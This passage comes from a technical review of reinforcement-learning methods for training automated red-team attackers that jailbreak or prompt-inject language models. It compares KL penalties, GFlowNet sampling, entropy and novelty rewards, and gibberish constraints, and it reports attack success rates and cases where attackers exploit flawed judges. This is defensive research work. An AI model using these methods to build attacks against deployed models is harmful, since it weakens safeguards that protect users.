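| Fine-tuned model | 3.53 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| Untuned model | 3.07 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 4.42 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| BAD | 4.28 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

(The original table gives AdvPrompter and BAD each other's citations, so their rows may be swapped.)

ASTPrompter succeeded about five times as often as the next best attacker, the fine-tuned model. According to the abstract, its prompts were also 2.1 times as likely under the defender, but that ratio matches the comparison with AdvPrompter. ASTPrompter's prompts were slightly less likely than the fine-tuned model's, and their typical perplexity was 39, against 21 for the untuned model. These results all come from one random seed. In a separate transfer experiment, Llama attacking Llama reached a mean unsafeness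 of 0.23, against 0.43 in the main comparison, possibly because γ was different.

Hardy and colleagues varied γ, which sets the weight on fluency, between 0 and 1. As they reduced that weight, more attacks succeeded and the prompts became more perplexing. Without the fluency term, a GPT-2 attacker's text soon turned into a string of obscenities. Yet for every attacker they tested, the low-perplexity prompts succeeded most often. These findings can both be true if most high-perplexity text fails but optimisation selects the high-perplexity text that works.

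The weak point in the realism argument is that the fluency term measures how likely the defender is to write the attack itself. That suits a base model that continues its own text, but people write a chatbot's prompts. The human-written BAD prompts had a typical perplexity of about 72 (or 83, if the rows are swapped), well above the untuned model's 21. A perplexity penalty would therefore fall more heavily on real people's attacks than on machine-written text.

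Fluent prompts can also exploit a judge's mistakes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained one attacker against an older hate-speech classifier. The attacker learned to write readable requests that the defender politely refused. In the paper's examples, the classifier scored these exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard scored them 0.02 or less.

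### Collapse onto one prompt

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study of planning tasks, finds that output diversity keeps falling during training without a KL term, and that adding the term preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

In red teaming, the KL penalty alone has not been enough to keep an attacker's prompts varied. Lee and colleagues trained an attacker with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a reward that included the penalty. The attacker ended up writing nearly the same prompt every time. That prompt worked 98% of the time on Gemma-2b-it, the model the attacker was trained against. It also worked on Mistral 7B, but never on the other nine models they tried.

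This collapse probably does not maximize the objective. An attacker that always writes the same prompt has a KL divergence equal to minus that prompt's log-probability under the reference. If the highest possible reward is 1 and β is 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues use for their own method, total collapse scores higher than not training at all only if the reference writes that prompt at least once in 22,000 tries, and few complete sentences are that common. Either the penalty on the REINFORCE attacker was much weaker, or training never came near the optimum. The second is plausible because REINFORCE learns only from prompts the attacker currently writes, so an attacker that repeats itself gets no information about other prompts.

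### A smaller space to search

Paulus and colleagues argue that readable text is easier to search, and a rough count illustrates this. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. A language model with a perplexity of 40 spreads most of its probability over something like 40²⁰, or 10³², of them. That is still far too many to try one by one, but a much larger share of these prompts are requests that a defender could answer harmfully.

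The clearest test is in *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026), which trained attackers with and without a reference model in the reward, using two different losses, and counted the distinct successful attacks each one found. Without the reference model, the attackers found none under either loss. The judge gave gibberish a toxicity score of 0.2 or 0.3 more or less at random, and the attackers learned to produce gibberish for those scores. Multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability raised the counts to 14 and 20. Only rejecting prompts below a minimum log-probability, instead of multiplying, raised them to 65 and 78. These results are good evidence that the search needs some restriction, but weaker evidence that it needs a KL-style one.

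Successful attacks on safety-tuned models are rare even among fluent prompts. When Lee and colleagues trained an attacker using PPO with a KL penalty and a novelty bonus, it found no working attack on Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat.

### The optimum as a distribution to sample

In the strongest version of this view, the attacker should sample from the distribution that optimises the KL-penalised objective instead of maximising a reward. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) explicitly says that red teaming should sample a broad range of harmful prompts and that the KL term keeps them natural and comprehensible.

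Suppose a prompt earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the optimal attacker's odds of success are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Kwon and colleagues measured a 0.23% success rate for a model fine-tuned on harmful prompts, the kind of model these methods use as the reference. Multiplying its odds by 22,000 gives a success rate of 98%, and the successful prompts keep the same proportions relative to each other as under the reference.

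Lee and colleagues try to reach such a distribution with a GFlowNet (generative flow network), a method for training a model to produce objects with probability proportional to a given score. They define the score of a prompt x as

$$R(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y\left[\log p_{judge}(\text{harmful}\mid x,y)\right]\right)\cdot \pi_{ref}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

with β = 0.1 and γ = 1. (This γ is unrelated to the one in ASTPrompter.) The first factor rewards harmful answers and the second rewards natural text. With γ = 1, this is the penalised optimum from the previous section, with the logarithm of the judge's probability as the reward.

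The logarithm heavily penalizes prompts that don't reliably elicit harmful answers. Lee and colleagues sample five answers per prompt. If the judge is certain that four are harmful but gives the fifth only a 1% probability of being harmful, the first factor falls to about 1/10,000 of its maximum. Yun and colleagues average the probabilities themselves, so for the same prompt the factor falls only to about 1/7 of its maximum.

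To sample in proportion to R, the attacker needs π(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of R over all prompts. Nobody can compute that sum, so the program learns an estimate of it along with the attacker's weights. It minimises the trajectory balance loss:

$$L(x) = \left(\log Z + \log \pi(x) - \log R(x)\right)^2$$

The loss is zero for every prompt only when the attacker's probabilities match the target probabilities. Suppose there are only two prompts, with scores of 3 and 1. Z is 4, and the target probabilities are 75% and 25%. An attacker that writes the first prompt 99% of the time has a loss of 0.08 on the first and 10.4 on the second. Training lowers the first probability and raises the second, so the attacker keeps writing both prompts.

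Where the samples come from matters as much as the loss. If they all came from the current attacker, the average gradient of this loss would be exactly twice the gradient of the KL divergence from the attacker to the target, the same divergence that ordinary KL-penalised training minimises. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes a similar criticism of FlowRL, a GFlowNet-style method for reasoning models, and concludes that FlowRL can still collapse.

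The trajectory balance loss is valid for prompts from any source. Lee and colleagues draw about half of their training prompts from a buffer of earlier prompts and sample the rest from the attacker, often at a randomly chosen temperature, which sets how random its choices are. The attacker can therefore still learn from a successful prompt that it no longer writes.

### What GFlowNet attackers found

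Lee and colleagues' attacker was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. After GFlowNet training, it did well against models without much safety training, but only 12% of its prompts worked on Gemma-2b-it. They attributed this to rewards being rare on safety-tuned models.

A second stage therefore collects every first-stage prompt with a judge score above 0.7 and a reference log-probability above −100, then trains a fresh copy of the reference model to imitate all of them equally. This stage takes less than 5% of the total training time, and it raised the success rate on Gemma-2b-it to 85%. The same prompts worked on ten other models at rates between 23% and 77%. Prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat worked on GPT-4o 65% of the time.

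The second stage also makes these results weaker evidence for the penalised target, because it uses the reference as a threshold above which a prompt's probability no longer matters. The first stage, which trains toward the penalised target, was very sensitive to β. Changing β raised either the attacker's success or its diversity and greatly reduced the other. After the second stage, β made little difference.

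Kwon and colleagues compared the methods independently on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, sorting the successful attacks among 1,024 prompts into clusters of similar meaning. PPO succeeded 92% of the time with 3 clusters, and Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet succeeded 94% of the time with about 18. The GFlowNet kept more variety, but far less than the two-outcome calculation above would suggest. (*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) has since extended the method to Turkish.)

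### Retraining the defender to widen the search

Yun and colleagues found a kind of collapse that the usual measure of diversity had missed. That measure is the average distance between vectors that represent the prompts' meanings. GFlowNet prompts scored as varied, but the published examples from attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct all ask how to find out where somebody is or lives. Yun and colleagues therefore also measured how often two prompts belong to different categories of harm.

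The remedy, Active Attacks, keeps the KL-penalised target and changes the defender. After every 1,000 training steps, it fine-tunes the defender to refuse the attacks found so far. Those attacks then stop earning rewards, so the optimum moves elsewhere. The method then resets the attacker to the reference model and empties its buffer. After 5,000 steps, it trains a final attacker on the successful prompts from all the rounds. The extra fine-tuning adds about 6% to the training time.

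The resulting prompts covered 6 of 11 harm categories. Yun and colleagues then fine-tuned four defenders on prompts from each method. Defenders trained on GFlowNet prompts failed on 28% of the Active Attacks prompts, while those trained on Active Attacks prompts failed on 0.2% of the GFlowNet prompts. Adding the Active Attacks procedure to REINFORCE and to PPO with a novelty bonus made those attackers stronger too.

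The penalised target was therefore not enough to spread the attacker across categories, but it did not prevent that either. Some of the gain may also come from weak attacks. For example, one listed success is a question about how doctors treat tetanus, which the judge classified as "specialized advice".

### Which model to stay close to

A prompt can be readable and still very improbable under the reference model. Lee and colleagues print three generated prompts that the judge rated almost equally harmful. Two are long and grammatical, if slightly muddled, with reference log-probabilities of −83 and −88. The third is a plain ten-word request at −26. The target distribution makes the short prompt more than 10²⁴ times as likely as either of the others. Length explains part of the gap, but the long prompts also average about −5 nats per word, against −2.6 for the short one. All three are above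 the second stage's threshold of −100, so imitation training would weight them equally.

Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that fluency and likelihood differ, but report that perplexity under a larger model matches human judgements of fluency more closely. A GPT-2 attacker wrote disjointed abuse when GPT-2 scored its fluency, but stayed on one topic when the larger GPT-2 XL scored it. A stronger reference model may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

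A different problem with a chat-tuned reference is that it may refuse to write attacks. Suppose it refuses 999 times out of 1,000. An attacker that never refuses, and otherwise writes exactly as the reference does, has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69, which is still less than the reward gained if attacks earn 1 and refusals earn 0. At β = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.07. The penalty is therefore a smaller obstacle than the lack of examples to learn from. At the start of training, the attacker writes one attack per thousand attempts, and most of those will fail.

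Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, address that lack. They train their attacker with GRPO and the standard KL penalty, at β = 0.01 and later 0.04. They start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model they consider short of knowledge about attacks, so they first fine-tune it on 2,000 attack examples with written reasoning, built from a collection of jailbreaks filtered for variety. They then train it to stay on topic and vary its prompts. Finally, it attacks three weakened copies of the defender, starting with the weakest, so that rewards are not too rare at first.

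Across eight defenders, the full method succeeded 65% of the time, with an average diversity score of 0.98. Without the initial examples, the success rate was 56% and the diversity score 0.86. Kwon and colleagues ran the released attacker on their own defender without retraining it. Only 7% of its prompts worked, but nearly all of those were distinct. The reward is also higher when prompts differ from one another, so these figures don't show how much of the variety comes from the KL term.

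The GFlowNet attackers use reference models without chat tuning. Lee and colleagues start from GPT-2 and Yun and colleagues from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and both groups first fine-tune their model on published sets of harmful prompts. ASTPrompter measures fluency under the defender, which also has no chat training.

The penalised optimum keeps the reference model's preferences, as *SAGE* (2026) also notes for reasoning models, so fine-tuning the reference on attacks determines which attacks incur a small KL penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls* concludes that a KL term preserves useful diversity when the base model is capable but can hold back learning when the base model is weak. In red teaming, a capable reference already writes many kinds of attack, so the initial examples matter as much as β. Guo and colleagues' examples raised both success and diversity, probably in part because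 the team had chosen them for variety.

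## The case for replacing the attacker's penalty

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their reference model on attacks because it was bad at generating them. Other researchers conclude from the same weakness that the attacker should not be penalized for diverging from the reference model. Instead, they reward variety directly and, where prompts need to be readable, penalize unreadable ones directly.

### The argument against the reference model

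*PISmith* makes the argument most directly. Its attacker hides an instruction in a document or web page, and the reward is 1 if the defender carries out the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. Nearly every attempt fails against a strong defence. With GRPO, the attacker learns nothing from a group in which all 15 attempts fail, because no attempt scores above the group's average. When one attempt works, the attacker converges on that wording before it finds a second kind of attack.

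The KL penalty rewards entropy, but it also includes a cross-entropy term. *PISmith* objects that this term pulls the attacker back towards a general-purpose model with no knowledge of attacking. Staying near the reference makes sense for a chatbot, whose reference is well behaved, but an attacker has to move far from its starting point to succeed and has no general abilities that need preserving. The method therefore keeps the entropy term and removes the cross-entropy term.

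Hong and colleagues made a similar argument two years earlier. They write that a higher β makes the prompts more varied, but also less effective if the reference model is not good at red teaming. Their entropy bonus pulls the attacker towards a uniform distribution, which lets it surpass the reference, but they keep the KL term as well. They also point out that neither the reward nor the KL penalty favors new prompts. An entropy bonus doesn't necessarily favor them either, because an attacker that picks uniformly at random from the same 1,000 prompts has an entropy of 6.9 nats but will never find another.

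The argument against the reference is strongest when the reference is an ordinary chat model. It is weaker for the GFlowNet attackers, whose reference models had already been trained on harmful prompts. The cross-entropy also discourages both unfamiliar attacks and gibberish, so anyone who removes it has to find another way to discourage gibberish or show that the task doesn't need one.

Most attacker-training methods still keep the KL term, but some give it very little weight. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of five attacker-training methods, both set its coefficient to 0.001. At that weight, a prompt that is 100 nats more probable under the attacker than under the reference loses only 0.1 of reward. These attackers are closer to having no KL penalty than the formulas suggest, and other reward terms mostly determine what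 they learn.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, face the same scarcity of successes as *PISmith* but keep a KL coefficient of 1.0 to stabilize training. They make the reward less sparse by having a second model compare each new attack with the best one so far and estimate the probability that the new one is more likely to work. If eight attacks all fail, their success scores are identical, but their comparison scores might range from 0.3 to 0.7, and GRPO can learn from those differences. Sparse rewards therefore don't require dropping the penalty. However, when Chen and colleagues attacked two small open models, they cut the coefficient to 0.1 "to permit greater exploration", which partly supports the case for weakening the penalty.

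### What an entropy bonus does

Suppose the attacker has a KL penalty with weight β and an entropy bonus with weight η. The derivation from the KL-only case carries over, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{ref}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\; e^{R(x)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

The bonus shrinks the ratios between the probabilities that the reference model assigns to different prompts. Zhao and colleagues set β = η, which makes the exponent on the reference probability one half, so a prompt that is 10,000 times less likely than another under the reference model counts as only 100 times less likely. With β = 0, the reference model drops out of the formula.

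For the three prompts from the earlier example, where the judge overrates a piece of gibberish, the best policies are:

| Objective | Ordinary question | Fluent attack | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 3.4% | 91.6% | 5.0% |
| Both, β = η = 0.1 | 13.5% | 70.1% | 16.4% |
| Entropy bonus alone, η = 0.1 | 0.007% | 1.8% | 98.2% |

The entropy bonus changes how evenly probability is spread across the prompts, but never which prompt ranks first. Gibberish therefore overtakes the fluent attack when β falls below 0.058, whatever the value of η. Without the KL term, reward alone determines the ranking, so any gibberish that the judge overrates ranks first.

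An entropy bonus can also produce gibberish that earns nothing, simply because there is so much of it. By the rough count given earlier, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, of which perhaps 10³² are readable. Suppose every readable prompt works and everything else fails. With η = 0.1, each working prompt gets 22,000 times the probability of a failing one, but the failing ones are so numerous that the working ones together get less than one part in 10⁵⁷. The bonus would need a weight below about 0.007 before working prompts made up half of the output. (This assumes a bonus on the entropy of the whole prompt. A bonus on the average entropy per token is 20 times weaker here.)

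The problem appears long before training gets near the optimum. *PISmith* notes that while nearly all attacks fail, the reward gives almost no gradient, so the entropy term dominates and flattens the choice of each token until the text falls apart. Its remedy is to switch the bonus off above a cap and to tie its weight to the average reward r̄:

$$\text{bonus} = \begin{cases}\eta(\bar r)\,H(\pi) & \text{if } H(\pi) < 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

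$$\eta(\bar r) = 0.001 + 0.009\times\frac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5}\quad\text{for } \bar r<0.5$$

The weight is 0.01 when no attacks succeed, 0.0088 when one in 15 succeeds, and 0.001 when half or more succeed. The cap appears to apply to entropy per token, where 0.5 nats is as random as an even choice among 1.65 tokens. Over 50 tokens, that still amounts to an even choice among about 70 billion prompts.

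Exploration is wasted if the attacker barely learns from its rare successes, so *PISmith* also multiplies the advantage (the score normalized relative to the group) of each successful attack by up to five. With one success in 15, GRPO gives the success an advantage of 3.74 and each failure −0.27. The multiplier is then 4.47, which raises the success's advantage to 16.7 and leaves the failures' unchanged. The multiplier shrinks to 1 as the average reward approaches one half.

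The cap stops the entropy bonus from producing nonsense, but the attacker can still learn to produce nonsense that earns reward, and *PISmith* has no separate term for readability. This is probably a smaller risk in its setting than in most red teaming, because its judge checks whether the defender carried out one specific instruction, which gibberish is unlikely to cause by accident. The user may also never read the document that contains the attack. An attacker rewarded by a general toxicity score has more opportunities to exploit its reward.

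Bullwinkel and colleagues raise a different objection, that entropy measures the choice of tokens, not strategy. An attacker can keep varying its wording while relying on the same trick. They found the adaptive bonus hard to tune in AdvGRPO and only slightly helpful for variety, and they suggest rewarding new strategies instead.

### Rewards for novelty

Unlike an entropy bonus, a novelty reward compares each prompt with the attacker's earlier ones. Hong and colleagues use two such rewards, one for wording and one for meaning.

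The wording reward is the negative of a prompt's SelfBLEU score, which is roughly the share of the prompt's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in earlier prompts, averaged over several values of n. If an earlier prompt was "how do I bake bread", then "how do I bake cake" repeats three of its four two-word runs and gets a low reward. "What is the recipe for a loaf" repeats none and gets the full reward, although it asks for nearly the same thing as the first prompt.

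The meaning reward catches such paraphrases. An embedding model φ turns each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, and the reward is the negative of the average cosine similarity to a set N of earlier prompts:

$$B(x) = -\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x'\in N}\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

Hong and colleagues compare each new prompt with every earlier one. Zhao and colleagues prove that this signal fades, since after t prompts a near-copy of the latest one changes the average similarity by at most about 2/(t + 1). Their own runs produce 512,000 prompts, so by the end repetition is barely penalized, and an attacker that has found one prompt unlike all the others can keep sending it.

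The nearest-neighbour reward compares each prompt with only the 16 most similar earlier prompts, because an average over all earlier prompts barely changes when the attacker repeats itself. Suppose an unusual prompt has a similarity of 0.1 to each of 100,000 earlier ones. If the attacker sends it 16 times, the average similarity for the next copy rises only from 0.1 to about 0.1001. But its 16 nearest neighbours are all exact copies, so the nearest-neighbour reward drops from −0.1 to −1, and the attacker has to try a different prompt to avoid the lower reward.

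Zheng and colleagues found that the n-gram score became too slow to compute as the history grew, so their version compares each prompt with a sample of at most three batches' worth of earlier prompts. An attacker could therefore repeat an old prompt undetected if the sample left it out. Their benchmark also includes CALM, which rewards each partial prompt if similar ones are rare in both the history and the attacker's current output. The attacker therefore gets feedback at every token instead of once at the end.

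Novelty rewards make the gibberish problem worse if nothing counteracts them. A random string shares no n-grams with any earlier prompt, so it gets the highest possible score for new wording. It makes sense that the methods with the strongest novelty rewards also use a classifier to detect gibberish.

### Charging for gibberish directly

A gibberish classifier judges whether an attack is readable without comparing it to how the attacker used to write. Zhao et al. and Zheng et al. use the same public classifier, which sorts text into noise, word salad, mild gibberish and clean text. Ideally, the classifier would accept a well-written attack of an unfamiliar kind, as a reader would, whereas a KL penalty lowers the attacker's reward for writing something unfamiliar.

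The simplest design subtracts a fixed weight times the classifier's probability that the prompt isn't clean. Suppose the three-prompt example uses the entropy bonus with η = 0.1 and replaces the KL penalty with this one at weight 1. If the classifier gives the gibberish a 100% chance of being unclean, the fluent attack gets 99.3% of the probability, more than it got under the KL penalty. If the classifier gives the gibberish only a 30% chance, the gibberish gets 73% of the probability. The design therefore depends on how the classifier scores the strings that training finds, and training pushes the attacker toward strings that the classifier scores wrongly.

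A KL penalty is harder to exploit in this way when the text is very strange. The classifier's penalty can't exceed its weight, and it is about the same for pure noise as for slightly more readable text, so an attacker that produces gibberish gets little signal to move back toward readable text. The KL penalty has no upper limit and grows with every improbable token. The comparison is less clear for mildly odd text, since a language model can also assign low probability to good prompts.

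The published examples suggest that it is easier for a prompt to pass as readable than to make sense. Zhao and colleagues trained Hong and colleagues' method with a gibberish penalty, and several of the resulting prompts they print contain long chains of hyphenated or run-together words. Several prompts from their own method are grammatical sentences with no discernible meaning. Either the classifier missed these, or the training objective allowed some failures.

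### A constraint with a learned price

A fixed weight has the same drawback as β: nobody knows the right value before training. Zhao and colleagues therefore set a limit on gibberish and let the program adjust the weight. In the form that Zheng and colleagues give, the attacker solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_{tox} + w\,J_{novel}\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{gib}\le\tau$$

where each J is an average over the attacker's prompts and w is the weight on novelty. J_tox measures how toxic the defender's answers are, and J_gib is the average gibberish cost. Both teams set the limit τ to 0.1. (Zhao and colleagues print the cost as minus the probability of clean text, which could never exceed 0.1. Their settings call it "not clean", so they presumably mean one minus that probability.)

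To enforce the limit, the program subtracts λ(J_gib − τ) from the objective. The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as the price of gibberish. The attacker learns to maximize the total while the program raises λ whenever the average cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. The plain rule in *RedRFT* and the rule in *DiveR-CT* are

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.1\,(J_{gib}-\tau) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda\, e^{\,0.2\,\lambda\,(J_{gib}-\tau)}$$

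Start both at λ = 1, and suppose that one batch breaks the limit and the next one keeps to it (leaving out momentum, which smooths the second rule):

| Batch | Average gibberish cost | Excess over limit | λ, plain rule | λ, DiveR-CT rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit broken | 0.30 | +0.20 | 1.020 | 1.041 |
| Limit kept | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1.015 | 1.030 |

The DiveR-CT rule automatically keeps λ positive and changes it faster when it is large. The same violation would raise λ from 5 to 6.1 under this rule, compared with 5.02 under the plain rule.

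In the three-prompt example, suppose the gibberish counts as 1 toward the limit and the other two prompts count as 0. The gibberish gets 0.4 more reward than the fluent attack, so the multiplier λ has to reach 0.4, where the two tie. That gap is exactly the judge's error, which someone choosing a fixed weight would have to guess. The best policy within the limit then writes the fluent attack 90% of the time and the gibberish 10% of the time. The limit applies only to the average, so anyone who needs every prompt to be readable must also filter the prompts afterwards.

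The tie also explains why such training tends to oscillate. The attacker's penalized reward is highest for pure gibberish just below λ = 0.4 and for no gibberish just above it, so the amount of gibberish can overshoot the limit in both directions while the multiplier λ adjusts. Zheng and colleagues report severe oscillations in the multiplier when its learning rate is wrong. Zhao and colleagues saw only small oscillations in the gibberish multiplier but large ones in a second multiplier, described below. They welcome the oscillations because the goal of red teaming is to collect prompts, not to produce a final attacker, and each oscillation may move the attacker out of a local optimum.

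Zheng and colleagues try to damp the swings with a different update, which minimizes

$$-\,y\log\lambda-(1-y)\log(1-\lambda)$$

where y is 1 if the current batch breaks the limit and 0 if it doesn't. This ignores the size of the violation, which makes it steadier. It also changes what λ means. The average of this loss is lowest when λ equals the share of batches that break the limit, so holding the price at 0.4 would require violations in 40% of batches. And because λ can't exceed 1, the price can't keep rising until the attacker complies, as a true Lagrange multiplier could.

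The second multiplier in *DiveR-CT* applies the same idea to attack success. The attacker only has to keep the average probability of an unsafe answer above a chosen level, such as 0.7, and is otherwise trained for novelty. Zhao and colleagues reason that an attack scoring 0.96 is hardly more useful than one scoring 0.83, and that the classifier may well have ranked them in the wrong order. This weakens one cause of gibberish, because the attacker gains less from pushing a flawed score to its maximum.

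### Asking a language model whether the prompt makes sense

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a much more capable model for the readability check. In AdvGRPO, GPT-4.1 rates each attack prompt on whether it is faithful to the harmful objective, follows the assigned attack strategy, and is coherent. They introduced this reward because the main reward scores only the defender's answer, so the attacker gets no feedback on its own text. The added reward also helps when attacks rarely succeed, since prompts that all fail can still differ in quality.

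The ratings combine by multiplication, so that a prompt can't earn much by doing well on one criterion alone. One rule of this type is

$$P = \frac{f\,(c+h)}{200}$$

with faithfulness f, compliance c and coherence h each marked out of 10. A prompt with full marks scores 1, and one that abandons the objective scores 0 however well it reads. Coherence has less power under such a rule. A prompt with full marks for the other two and none for coherence would still score 0.5. In practice an incoherent prompt would probably lose marks on the other criteria as well, because the judge couldn't tell what it was asking for.

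AdvGRPO adds the prompt reward to the attack reward instead of multiplying them. It normalizes each reward within the group, takes their weighted sum, and normalizes again. Suppose one of four attempts is gibberish that the answer judge wrongly scores as a success. Its attack reward is 1 and its prompt reward is 0, while the other three attempts get 0.2 and 0.8. After the first normalization, the gibberish has an attack reward of +1.73 and a prompt reward of −1.73. With equal weights these cancel, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The result would be the same if its prompt reward were 0.75 instead of 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. This keeps a reward that varies little from being outweighed by one that varies more, but it also means a slightly awkward prompt can be penalized as much as a nonsensical one.

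A large model should be better than a small classifier at telling a meaningful sentence from a merely grammatical one. It can still be wrong, and in AdvGRPO its mistakes in judging prompts may coincide with its mistakes in other roles, because GPT-4.1 also judges the answers and serves as the defender when only the attacker trains. Bullwinkel and colleagues add fixed checks for failures they observed. One sets the prompt reward to zero if the text contains code blocks, headers or numbered lists, which are signs that the attacker has started answering the harmful request itself. They also keep the KL penalty, so the judge supplements the reference model rather than replacing it.

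### More settings to tune

Each replacement removes one hyperparameter and adds several. *PISmith* drops β and adds an entropy cap, two entropy weights, a reward threshold and a limit on the success multiplier. *DiveR-CT* has two novelty weights, a number of neighbours, two limits and a learning rate for the multipliers, and also keeps small KL and entropy terms. Zhao and colleagues tried three learning rates and saw little difference, but Zheng and colleagues found the choice important enough to design a new update rule.

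Some of the new settings are easier to choose than β. For example, a red team can decide before training to allow, on average, at most a 10% chance of gibberish, and that limit keeps its meaning when the defender or the scale of the reward changes. A setting of β = 0.1 doesn't have these advantages, and neither do most of the weights on novelty and entropy.

Novelty rewards also make a training run harder to check. With a KL penalty and a fixed defender, a formula gives the best policy, so a researcher can at least ask how far training has fallen short of it. A novelty reward makes the best policy change during training even if the defender stays fixed, because the value of each prompt depends on everything the attacker has already written.

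## What experiments show about attack strength, gibberish and variety

Weakening the attacker's penalty should produce gibberish and repetition if the reference model keeps the attacker useful, but stronger attacks if the reference model holds it back. Several experiments bear on this question, but most changed other things at the same time. Many also reduce variety to a single number, which can make an attacker that keeps rephrasing one trick look varied.

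### What the penalty charges for

An attacker model can write gibberish, repeat one prompt, or keep rewording one strategy. The KL penalty differs greatly across these behaviors. In the table below, the penalty is the sum over a prompt's tokens, and a successful attack receives a reward of 1.

| What the attacker does | KL (nats) | Charge at β = 0.1 | Charge at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses a strategy that the reference uses one time in ten | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.002 |
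| Always sends one 50-token prompt, at −2 nats per token under the reference | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Writes 50 tokens of gibberish, each 5 nats less likely under the reference than under the attacker | 250 | 25 | 0.25 |

At β = 0.1, the penalty for gibberish or word-for-word repetition outweighs any reward an attack can earn, but the penalty for sticking to one strategy is small. If that strategy succeeds 40 percentage points more often than the others, the best policy uses it 86% of the time. Raising β to 0.4 would reduce that share to 23%, but the attacker could then multiply its odds of success by at most 12, so one that started with a 1% success rate would reach only 11%. At β = 0.001, the penalty is too small to prevent gibberish, repetition or reliance on one strategy.

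In theory, a moderate KL penalty should produce readable text and varied wording, but not much variety in strategy. This assumes that training gets close to the best policy, which it may not.

### Experiments that changed only the coefficient

Perez and colleagues ran the first such comparison in 2022. Their attacker and defender were both versions of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and the attacker wrote questions to open a conversation. After fine-tuning the attacker on successful questions, they trained it with A2C (advantage actor-critic, an older algorithm related to PPO) at three values of the KL weight α, from 0.3 to 0.4.

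Without training, 3.7% of the attacker's questions drew offensive replies. At α = 0.3, over 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. At α = 0.4, the questions were about as varied as those written by paid human adversaries, and about as likely to draw an offensive reply.

A rough calculation shows why the penalty allowed this. Suppose the fine-tuned model used "invisible" in 1% of questions. Raising that to 78% requires a KL divergence of at least 3.1 nats, which lowers the reward by about 1.3 at the weakest penalty setting if the penalty is summed over tokens. A reply that the classifier rated 99% likely to be offensive earned 4.6, so if 40% of replies were like that, they would add about 1.8 to the average reward, more than the penalty takes away.

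Perez and colleagues did not set the KL weight to zero in any run of this experiment, so the jump from 3.7% to 40% measures the effect of training, not of the KL penalty. They also kept sampling until they had enough distinct questions, which hides word-for-word repetition. They describe the questions from all their methods as fluent but did not score fluency.

In 2024, Hong and colleagues varied β on a much smaller model. A GPT-2 attacker with 137 million parameters added up to ten tokens to the first four words of a film review, and a GPT-2 defender continued the text. They trained with PPO and tried β values above and below their default of 0.001. Higher values made the prompts more varied but less effective, and no value matched their novelty-reward method on both variety and effectiveness. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 also increased variety, but less than the novelty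 rewards did. They measured variety by shared word sequences and distance between embeddings, and did not measure readability in this comparison.

In both experiments, a weaker penalty gave a stronger attacker, but in *VERA* (2025) an intermediate penalty worked best. *VERA* treats attack prompts as a probability distribution to infer, and trains the attacker to maximize the expected log-probability of success minus its KL divergence from a prior language model. When the KL term has a coefficient of 1, this is exactly the Bayesian reading that Korbak and colleagues gave. Of the coefficients tested (0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2), 0.8 gave the highest success rate, 94.0%. Success fell modestly at 1.2 and was much lower without the penalty.

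*VERA* attributes the poor result at β = 0 to collapse onto a few prompts or degenerate text. This is plausible, and would mean that the penalty can strengthen an attacker by keeping its search going. The results may differ from those of Hong and colleagues because the tasks differ. GPT-2 is easy to provoke into toxic text, so Hong and colleagues' attacker needed less help finding its first successes. If so, success rises and then falls as β increases, and the best β depends on how hard the defender is to attack.

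All of these comparisons are uncertain without many runs, because results vary between random seeds. Hong and colleagues trained a plain KL-penalised attacker against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct four times, changing only the seed. The runs produced 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 distinct prompts that drew a reply with a toxicity score above 0.9. Two runs produced successful but repetitive attacks, and the other two produced varied prompts that mostly failed. A researcher who did only one run per value of β could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the penalty.

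### Removing the penalty, with and without adapters

Zheng and colleagues tested removing the KL term in their benchmark, *RedRFT*. They trained GPT-2 attackers with PPO on 50,000 queries against defenders that were also versions of GPT-2, using three seeds per setting. In a heading, they call both the KL term and low-rank adapters "necessary", but their results support only part of that claim. Removing the KL term from Hong and colleagues' method hardly changed the score, while removing both the KL term and the adapters lowered it a lot. Zheng and colleagues describe no run with the KL term but without adapters, so either the adapters matter on their own or each can substitute for the other.

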